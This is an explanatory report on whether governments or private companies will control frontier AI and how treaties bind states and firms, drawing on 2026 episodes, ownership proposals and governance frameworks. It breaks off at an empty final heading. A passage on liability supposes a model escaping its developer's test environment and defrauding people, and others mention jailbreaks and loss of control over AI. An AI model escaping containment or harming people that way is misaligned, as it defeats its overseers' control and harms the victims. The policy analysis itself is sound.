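# Whether States or Private Firms Will Control Transformative AI, and How Treaties Could Bind Each

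## What control of AI development means, and whom a treaty binds

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change economies and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Private companies do most of the work towards it, chiefly in the United States and China, and the two governments take a growing part in decisions that the companies used to make alone. Who ends up in charge matters for international law as well as for politics, because a treaty on AI would bind states, and states do not currently build the most capable models. It is therefore hard to judge what such a treaty could achieve without knowing who would have to change their behaviour and who could make them.

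### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American companies developing frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones.

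Counts for 2025 also indicate that companies build almost all known frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a dataset of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models counted for that year, and universities working alone produced one. American organisations contributed to 50 and Chinese organisations to 30, while South Korea came third with five. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The dataset does not cover every model, and it would presumably omit any secret government programme.

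A Chinese company counts as "private" here if the state does not own it, even if its shares trade on a stock exchange, as those of the developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax do. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) reports that Chinese AI firms rely heavily on equity and bank loans, and predicts that state-led investment will stay focused on chips rather than on frontier developers. Some developers do receive state money. When DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The Chinese frontier can fairly be called mostly private, though not free of state involvement.

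### Ownership and the four decisions

Ownership of a model concerns who holds the legal title, books the revenue and can sell the company. Control is the power to make four decisions about the model, and someone other than the owner can have that power.

- **What to train.** Someone chooses which model to build next, how much computing power to spend on it and which abilities to aim for.
- **Who holds the weights.** Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy, and enough computers, can run it.
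- **When to release.** Release authority is the power to decide whether and when a model becomes available to others.
- **Who may use it.** A developer might serve every paying customer, or only a few dozen vetted organisations.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, divides control similarly, into custody, release authority, access controls and "ultimate decision rights", and places seizing a company at the far end of a long scale of government control. A hypothetical case shows how far along that scale a government can go without buying any shares.

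Suppose that a company called Bexley owns a powerful model, including its weights. War threatens, and its government passes an emergency statute. A ministry now sets Bexley's training schedule and orders a cyber-defence model in place of the coding assistant the company had planned. Soldiers move the only copies of the weights to an army data centre, where Bexley's engineers work under supervision. A security council sets the release date and decides who may use the model, so far only two government agencies. Bexley's shares still trade. The company still owns the model, records it as an asset and can sue anyone who copies it, but the government decides how it is developed and used.

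No frontier developer is known to be in Bexley's position, but one has temporarily lost part of its control. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It complied, though it thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. It objected to how the government used its power more than to the power itself, writing that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory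 process.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the change as part of a run of "flip-flopping". The department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic owned the models throughout, and the directive, as the company described it, did not transfer the weights or dictate what Anthropic trained next. The government had intervened in only two of the four decisions, release and use.

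OpenAI's case is less clear because the government made a request rather than giving an order. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public, and the administration cleared a wide launch in July. The Center for American Progress reads the company's consent as a response to an implicit threat, since Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show why OpenAI agreed. A company that agrees to a request gives up less control than one under orders, though this may not hold if refusing would have consequences.

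The fourth decision was then directly at issue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving selected organisations early access to models with strong cybersecurity skills, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), relying on a CNBC report with two unnamed sources, said that by mid-July the partner lists needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. In October the administration had still not published its framework for such models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Any exact account of Washington's authority over releases therefore rests partly on leaks.

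Ownership can also come without control. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), its first outside funding. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) described the deal's structure as a way to preserve the founder's control. Investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. Tencent, one of the biggest outside investors, therefore owns a share of the proceeds but has no vote on what DeepSeek trains. The exception was China's state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang himself was the largest backer, with around 20 billion yuan, the South China Morning Post reported.

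The same caution applies to an American proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). This would make the government a part-owner, but on its own the stake would give officials much less say over a release than the June directive did, which involved no shares.

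The four decisions also constrain one another. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours because customers reached it through the company's own service and never had a copy. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, cannot do that. Once others have copies, neither the owner nor its government can take them back or decide who may use the model. Release is irreversible in this way for a good part of the field. Stanford HAI found that access through a developer's interface was the most common form of release in 2025, at 45 of 95 notable models, with unrestricted open weights second.

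Cloud companies may also hold some control. Frontier models often run on their computers, and public reporting suggests that one such company, Amazon Web Services, alerted officials to the Fable 5 problem. The Cairo Review infers that developers, cloud providers and governments may end up sharing effective control over release. One episode is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason to ask who can enforce each decision.

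### How a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the treaty that sets the rules for treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. States can consent in several ways (Article 11). For major treaties, a representative usually signs first and the state later ratifies, formally accepting the obligation. Between signing and ratifying, a state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join (Article 18).

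Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this central rule *pacta sunt servanda*, roughly "keep your agreements". Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. The state is still in breach if its parliament votes down the necessary statute or a court strikes it down. A state may rely on its domestic law only if its consent to the treaty manifestly violated its own fundamental rules on who may conclude treaties.

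The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The duty to keep treaties is older than the Convention, however, and the Convention's preamble calls it "universally recognized". American officials have also long accepted many of the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent, which Article 35 requires to be express and in writing. American and Chinese organisations produce most notable models, so an AI treaty that either country declined to join would leave much of frontier development uncovered. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a party's duties would extend to a foreign company's data centre there.

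Companies cannot become parties to a treaty between states, and a treaty does not normally give them duties directly. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) sees this as a structural problem for any binding AI regime, since corporate laboratories design nearly all of the most powerful models. The usual solution is for each party to impose the treaty's rules on people and companies under its jurisdiction through domestic law, called implementing law. A treaty could instead place obligations on corporations directly, which Baker calls less common. Even then, states would probably have the main responsibility for enforcement.

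The treaty rules that Baker surveys correspond fairly well to the four decisions. A duty to notify other parties before a large training run would apply to the first, compulsory security for weights to the second, safety tests before release to the third, and bans on particular applications to the fourth. Each rule has to change the behaviour of whoever makes the decision it covers.

Suppose that before the emergency statute, when Bexley still ran itself, its country and a neighbour ratified a treaty under which each must tell the other before anyone on its territory starts a very large training run. Bexley has no duty to report until its country's parliament passes an implementing law that requires developers to report such runs to a ministry, which forwards the reports to the neighbour. If Bexley then hides a run, it breaks domestic law, and the ministry can fine it or shut the run down.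 If the ministry finds out and does nothing, the country breaches its duty to the neighbour. Any complaint from the neighbour is against the government in both cases. Whether a government also answers for what a company does on its own initiative depends on attribution (the legal step that makes someone's conduct count as the state's) and due diligence (a state's duty to take reasonable steps against certain private harms abroad).

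Under the emergency statute, the ministry that would have fined Bexley for a hidden run is the one that ordered it. The treaty is simpler to apply on paper, because the government can comply by giving itself an instruction and needs no law to pass on the duty. But the neighbour has lost the one body inside the country whose job was to catch violations, so it must rely on verification, the means by which parties check on each other.

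A rule for a firm needs a government willing to enforce it, while a rule for a state-run programme, meaning AI development that a government owns or operates, requires the government to restrain itself. This difference may not make private AI easier to bind by treaty, because a government can depend on its companies so heavily that it will not punish them. A single state programme might also be easier to stop than a dozen firms, since one order from the top would do it. Determining which is easier to bind, if either is, requires evidence about particular governments, firms and treaties.

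### The three views

There are three main views on who will make the four decisions as AI grows more capable. The first is that governments will take over, either by running their own programmes or by nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that they should. The second is that private firms will stay in charge, an outcome that R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends. Both pieces argue about what should happen, which is weak evidence about what will. The third view is that firms will own the models and governments will direct them, often called soft nationalization, which according to The Cairo Review is already under way in the United States. Some of the disagreement is about means: who has the money, computing power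 and staff to build frontier models, whether the US government has the legal power to compel or seize a developer, and how far the Chinese government already directs its own developers. The rest is about law, including whom the present rules and pledges bind, when a state is responsible for a developer's conduct, and whether a treaty could bind a private firm or make a government's own programme comply.

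## The view that governments will take over

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner did not believe a startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and he expected the last stage of the race to happen inside a secure government facility. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the country might set up such a project, his essays brought the idea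 into the mainstream.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. The commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy, according to the news report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*.

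The US government at first moved away from controlling AI. In January 2025 the new administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. Officials have since become far more involved, but through orders and requests to private companies, as with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump said no when TIME asked him in September 2026 whether he would nationalise the frontier labs. The United States has no publicly known AGI project. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028 and could still come true, but that would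 now require a change of policy or a project that already exists in secret.

### Why its holders expect it

The argument from military power starts with the state's close involvement in developing nuclear weapons, space flight and telecommunications. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that frontier AI is an exception, and Aschenbrenner thought the exception could not last. He called superintelligence the country's "most important national defense project" (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). On this view, no president would let a company's board choose who gets a model that could decide the outcome of a war.

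Some people who fear a national project share part of this expectation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. They had not seen a credible account of how light government involvement could remain stable, and they expected governments to step in as AI became more important militarily and economically.

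*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, makes the good objection that most military technologies did not develop the way the atomic bomb did. To keep a technology from a rival, a government must find a hard step that the rival cannot repeat. "Cognitive scaffolding", the software built around a model to make it more capable, did not look like such a step, because a few engineers at one startup had built a fairly effective version in a few months. If the hard step is making chips, a government can guard the chips without running an AI laboratory. Private contractors also build many American weapons. Governments want control over decisive weapons, but history doesn't show that they need to own the firms that make them.

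Espionage gives the view firmer support. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* described all the American frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Both claims are hard to check because competent spy services hide what they steal. Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026, and it is still unclear whether he was right.

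RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, has defined five security levels for AI model weights. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Stopping a leading intelligence service requires the fifth level. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND also concluded that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help.

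Belfield's assessment is two years old, and the labs may have improved their security since then. Even if the assessment is accurate, it does not justify a full takeover. Intelligence agencies could help a company guard its model weights, or even hold them, and still let the company choose what to train and when to release it. Belfield himself suggests that firms seek such support. The argument therefore mostly concerns who holds the weights, and it does not apply to a model whose developer publishes them.

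Others who hold this view care more about consent than about spies. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the technology's future "with no democratic input", as his office puts it in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), where he calls the issue one of sovereignty and says the people must win. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to raise share prices, but he regards both possibilities as reasons to take the technology away from its owners.

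This argument is about who ought to decide, so it supports a forecast only if enough voters agree with it. Some executives fear they will. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had been telling other chief executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him blaming companies that boast of replacing workers with AI. Karp was warning against nationalization, so his prediction was not wishful thinking, but he had a reason to exaggerate because he wanted his peers to be more careful about what they said.

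### Forms a takeover could take

Full nationalization gives the state the most control, because as owner it has the legal right to make all four decisions. The engineers can still resign, so the state is not guaranteed to keep them.

A centralised national project could leave AI companies in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The government might not have to buy out any companies, because if it reserved enough of the country's computing power for itself, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether existing law would allow this is contested.

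Barnett and Scher compared such a project with the light-touch arrangement of early 2025 and with their own preferred plan, in which governments build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide and eventually use them. They rated how much of each danger every path carries:

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
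| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt, and nobody has measured these risks, but their reasoning is still useful. A single project can apply the same safeguards everywhere, and terrorists have fewer places from which to get a dangerous model. But it also gives whoever runs it powers that nobody else can match, and Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the failures it would have to avoid. A race between governments also makes war more likely. Government control doesn't solve the technical problem of keeping advanced AI under human control, which they rate as equally dangerous in public and private hands.

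Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a national project would be wise, but proposes ways to make one less dangerous, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse new training runs. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could object to decisions anonymously through a formal channel. A separate division would prepare for crises, including theft of the model's weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case its leaders decided that racing was too dangerous.

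These sensible-looking safeguards depend on the people they are meant to restrain. Congress would have to write strong limits into a programme it had probably created to win a race, and a president would have to obey the board when it refused a training run. If the president ignored the board, outsiders might not find out, since a project built to keep out foreign spies would presumably be hard for foreign inspectors to enter too.

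To address the danger of concentration, Belfield proposes sharing the project among countries. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models at heavily secured facilities. It would begin with a pilot, grow as results justified more money, absorb the remaining private projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Companies and allies would join because membership gave them access to scarce AI chips. Belfield argues that such a partnership would be more legitimate, less open to misuse, and less likely to provoke rivals than a project run by one country or by the big technology companies.

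If several governments belonged to the partnership, a single leader would find it harder to use the models alone, at least if the allies had a real veto, which a partnership led by the United States might not give them. China would also have little reason to see an American-led bloc as neutral. Belfield assumes that ever larger training runs will keep producing better models, until the runs cost more than almost any company can afford. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if that trend failed, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

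### The public-ownership proposals of 2026

Most of the American debate in 2026 has been about government ownership of shares in AI companies. On 18 June Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI or advanced robotics. The Treasury would receive 50 percent of every class of equity, all of it newly issued, though news reports often mention only half the voting shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and hand them over. Someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

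Sanders's office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 for every American. But the fund could not sell its shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit. The first payments may therefore not come for a long time.

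BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and gives its last action as referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

OpenAI's offer is voluntary and a tenth of the size. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) values the 5 percent stake that Altman has suggested at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund. No other leading lab had agreed to do the same when the offer became public in July. The Financial Times, which broke the story, described the talks as conceptual and reported that a deal might need an act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI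 mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the Sanders version.

Trump has been friendly to the idea without committing to it. In June he told reporters that a public partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". In the TIME interview he ruled out nationalization, but when then asked why the government did not take shares in the labs as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

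The Intel precedent dates from August 2025, when the government converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor production, into a 9.9 percent stake in the company at $20.47 a share. Lichtenberg reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had estimated by June 2026 that the administration held interests in roughly 20 private companies. A deal with an AI lab would follow an established practice, but Trump had announced none by October.

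Ackerman wants the government to nationalise AI companies without compensating their owners, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to do it. He ruled out compensation after some readers thought his first call for nationalisation meant a bailout, and one pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman is a columnist, and he presents his proposal partly as a way to get the American left used to talking about taking industries from their owners.

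### What a shareholding would let the government decide

Suppose there is no emergency, and Bexley, the imaginary AI company, has 100 shares with one vote each, 60 of them owned by its founder. If shareholders donate five shares to the government, the founder still wins every ordinary vote. The government gets a claim on dividends, but it can't change the training plan, demand a copy of the weights, delay a release or choose the users. OpenAI would be at least as hard to influence this way. Its nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the business and legally controls it, and The Next Web reports that the voting rights of a government stake are unsettled. The Intel deal did not give the government a board seat.

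The terms of a stake can matter far more than its size. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions no matter how little of the company it represents. If Bexley issued the government a golden share that covered model releases, the government could veto releases with that single share. None of the reports on OpenAI's offer mentions such a right.

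Sanders's bill would change much more. Bexley would issue 100 new shares to the Treasury, and the founder's holding would fall from 60 percent to 30. Seven commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, would cast half of the votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. These directors could lawfully put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. They could oppose the budget for a training run or press for a rule that the board must approve each release. The commission would not hold the weights, but it could push for better security.

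A shareholder with exactly half of the votes can block a proposal that needs a majority, but needs another shareholder's support to pass one. That fits Sanders's stated aim of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". Saying no through shareholder votes and board meetings is slower than doing so through an order like the June directive.

The bill also forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the government's directors have the same goals. If the ban did work, it might stop the commission from slowing several rivals at once, which a treaty limit on training would require. The government would then need a separate law to implement the treaty, just as it would if it owned no stake in the companies.

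Ownership could make a government less willing to restrain the companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion and give Washington a financial reason to help the company grow. Under Sanders's plan, the public would have the same incentive, because a treaty that slowed the companies' growth could also shrink everyone's annual payment.

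## The view that private firms will stay in charge

Most defenders of private control argue that firms should keep control of transformative AI, rather than predict that they will. The prediction rests mainly on the current situation, in which private companies have most of the money, computing power and staff, and no national government or international body openly runs a frontier project. That situation doesn't determine what a president would do in a crisis. Those who recommend private control think firms would use it better than a government would, or share it more widely. Someone can agree and still expect a government takeover, as Alex Karp seemed to when he warned his fellow executives.

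### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be free to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping it.

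Bostrom's example is an American public company with three classes of shares. All three earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B ten, and a class C a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. Investors from any one country, including rivals such as China, could hold perhaps 20 percent.

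Voting rules like these would matter a great deal, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose Bexley issues 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, and every share earns the same profit. Investors from a country outside the framework buy 200 class A shares, the full 20 percent. They receive a fifth of the profits but only 1.7 percent of the votes. If their country joins the framework, they can exchange some of their shares for all 90 class B shares, which raises their share of the votes to 8.6 percent. The owners of the ten class C shares have about 85 percent of the votes in both cases.

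Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, and a company could choose flatter voting ratios. But founders who want to stay in control have little reason to do so, and DeepSeek's founder gave most of his outside investors no votes. The scheme does at least give a country a commercial reason to join an AI agreement.

The host government, presumably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Its leaders would repeat the promise from time to time, and ideally write it into laws and treaties. The government could still ban an unsafe product, insist on vetting staff, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

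Since a government might break its word, Bostrom also suggests ways to make seizure harder. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad. It could also set up its American data centres to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending them signed messages, so that, say, two-thirds of those governments could halt the data centres by withholding their messages. A switch like that could in principle also enforce a treaty limit on training, though it is hard to imagine the US government agreeing to such a switch.

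These precautions conflict with security. Keeping weights in several countries protects shareholders from the American government, but it gives foreign spies more places to steal the weights from. Bostrom would spread data centres only as far as security allows, which may not be very far if Aschenbrenner was even partly right about espionage.

Foreign shareholding is also supposed to make countries less eager to race. At present, a government that expects an American company to reach AGI first might try to beat or sabotage it. As a shareholder, that government would get part of the profits and some say over what the company sells, and its richest and most powerful citizens might have their own money at stake. Bostrom doesn't think this would persuade America's rivals to abandon their projects today, but it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear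 that racing risked catastrophe, a share of the winner's gains might persuade a rival to step back.

He concedes that dividends do not remove the military worry. The host government could forbid exports of the best models, and foreign shareholders would then profit from an AGI they could not use. The June order against Anthropic was a mild example, and nothing suggests that owning shares would have exempted a foreigner from it.

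Bostrom argues against nationalization mainly on grounds of fairness. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8 percent. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. Private ownership is therefore slightly less unequal by this measure, and taxes on profits and dividends in many countries would spread the gains further.

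That gap is small, and the figure for shareholdings is a rough estimate. The coefficient also measures wealth better than power, especially if some shares carry a thousand votes. An American with no savings can vote against a president but has no say at a shareholders' meeting, which is close to what Sanders and Ackerman object to. Bostrom replies that charities and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that a state project might not be democratic either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, did not find out until after Roosevelt's death. That secrecy is a good reason to doubt that nationalization would bring public control, but it doesn't show that the public has consented to private control.

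Part of the model has come closer to reality now that Anthropic is publicly traded. In 2025 the company was privately held, and Bostrom listed reasons for such companies to stay private, such as not having to disclose sensitive information that competitors could read. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, after a share sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

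The host government seems further from making the promises Bostrom wants. Trump's "no" to nationalization might count as an informal pledge, but he has left open the possibility of taking shares. Sanders's stock tax is the sort of measure those promises are supposed to rule out.

Bostrom expects rich and powerful investors to resist such moves. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. In it, Mike Masnick describes OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". He says the venture capitalists who had raged against President Biden's much weaker AI policies were not complaining. The article is a polemic, but his observation is plausible, since investors who depend on a president's goodwill may prefer a deal to a fight.

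### Thierer's case against government control

In June 2026, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argued against both outright nationalization and a "soft" kind, by which he meant equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He wrote that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralized experiments.

Thierer's central argument is that markets discover which technical approaches and business models work. Nobody knows this in advance, so many firms try different ones and the failures drop out. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop. He thinks the history of state control over communications technologies shows that such control endangers innovation, free speech and national competitiveness. He would address worries about AI with broad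 taxes and general rules. Two weeks later, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman presented Sanders's bill as the quickest way to destroy American leadership in AI.

The argument works well for mistakes that a company can undo. If a firm backs the wrong coding assistant, it loses money and its competitors learn something. But a firm can't take back the published weights of a model that can help people build biological weapons. Competition can also reward carelessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. Thierer's general rules might prevent that, but only if somebody wrote them in time and enforced them against very rich companies.

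Thierer's essay is also poor evidence that firms will keep control. He wrote it because support for government ownership was spreading, and he thought progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks and even AI companies might back it.

### Private regulators and the firm that leaves

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would leave the rule-writing to private bodies that the government licenses. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he doubts that a public agency could keep up with the technology. Agencies are slow to adopt new tools, and Congress may not fund them even when both parties support their work. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. A single regulator would also give every profession that AI threatens, from law to medicine, one place to lobby for protection. His alternative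 has five parts:

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
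5. The commission audits the private bodies too, and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer which that body certified then loses its protection.

Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a phone. The shield would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue the company. People harmed by a user's misuse would give up a claim against a rich company without having had a say in the bargain. Ball also considers limiting the full shield to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

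The threat to revoke a body's licence should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, because a disaster at one client could make all the others lose their protection from lawsuits. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It might also be hard to use, because if most of the industry had joined the same body, the commission could not revoke its licence without exposing most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

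In 2025 Ball saw no path to a global system of AI governance. He argued that private governance was the approach most likely to help countries cooperate in the long term, because private bodies "operate more readily across international lines than do governments". He gave no example, but part of the claim is plausible. An auditor can open offices in London and Singapore without waiting for a treaty, and a developer that sells in both places would probably rather meet one set of standards.

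A private regulator has little power over a firm that leaves. Suppose that Bexley fails an audit, quits its regulator and moves its next training run to a country that has no such scheme. The regulator can withdraw Bexley's certificate and publish the reasons, but it can't fine the company, seize its computers or stop the run. Losing the certificate would expose Bexley to lawsuits at home, but that penalty depends on the home country's legislature and courts. It would change nothing in the new country, where the certificate never protected Bexley from lawsuits. Any further pressure would also have to come from a government. Bexley's home country could ban its products, or the new host could pass a law of its own.

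Customers, insurers and investors could also insist on a certificate. That might be enough to discipline a company that sells to banks, but it would matter much less to one that gives its weights away or is backed by a government.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to voluntary monitoring. Amodei had compared the role of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to that of bank regulators. Karpf answers that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Ball's private bodies could still be useful to a treaty, since several countries could recognise the same auditors and standards, but each country would need an implementing law to give the auditors' findings any force.

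### Anthropic's six-week delay

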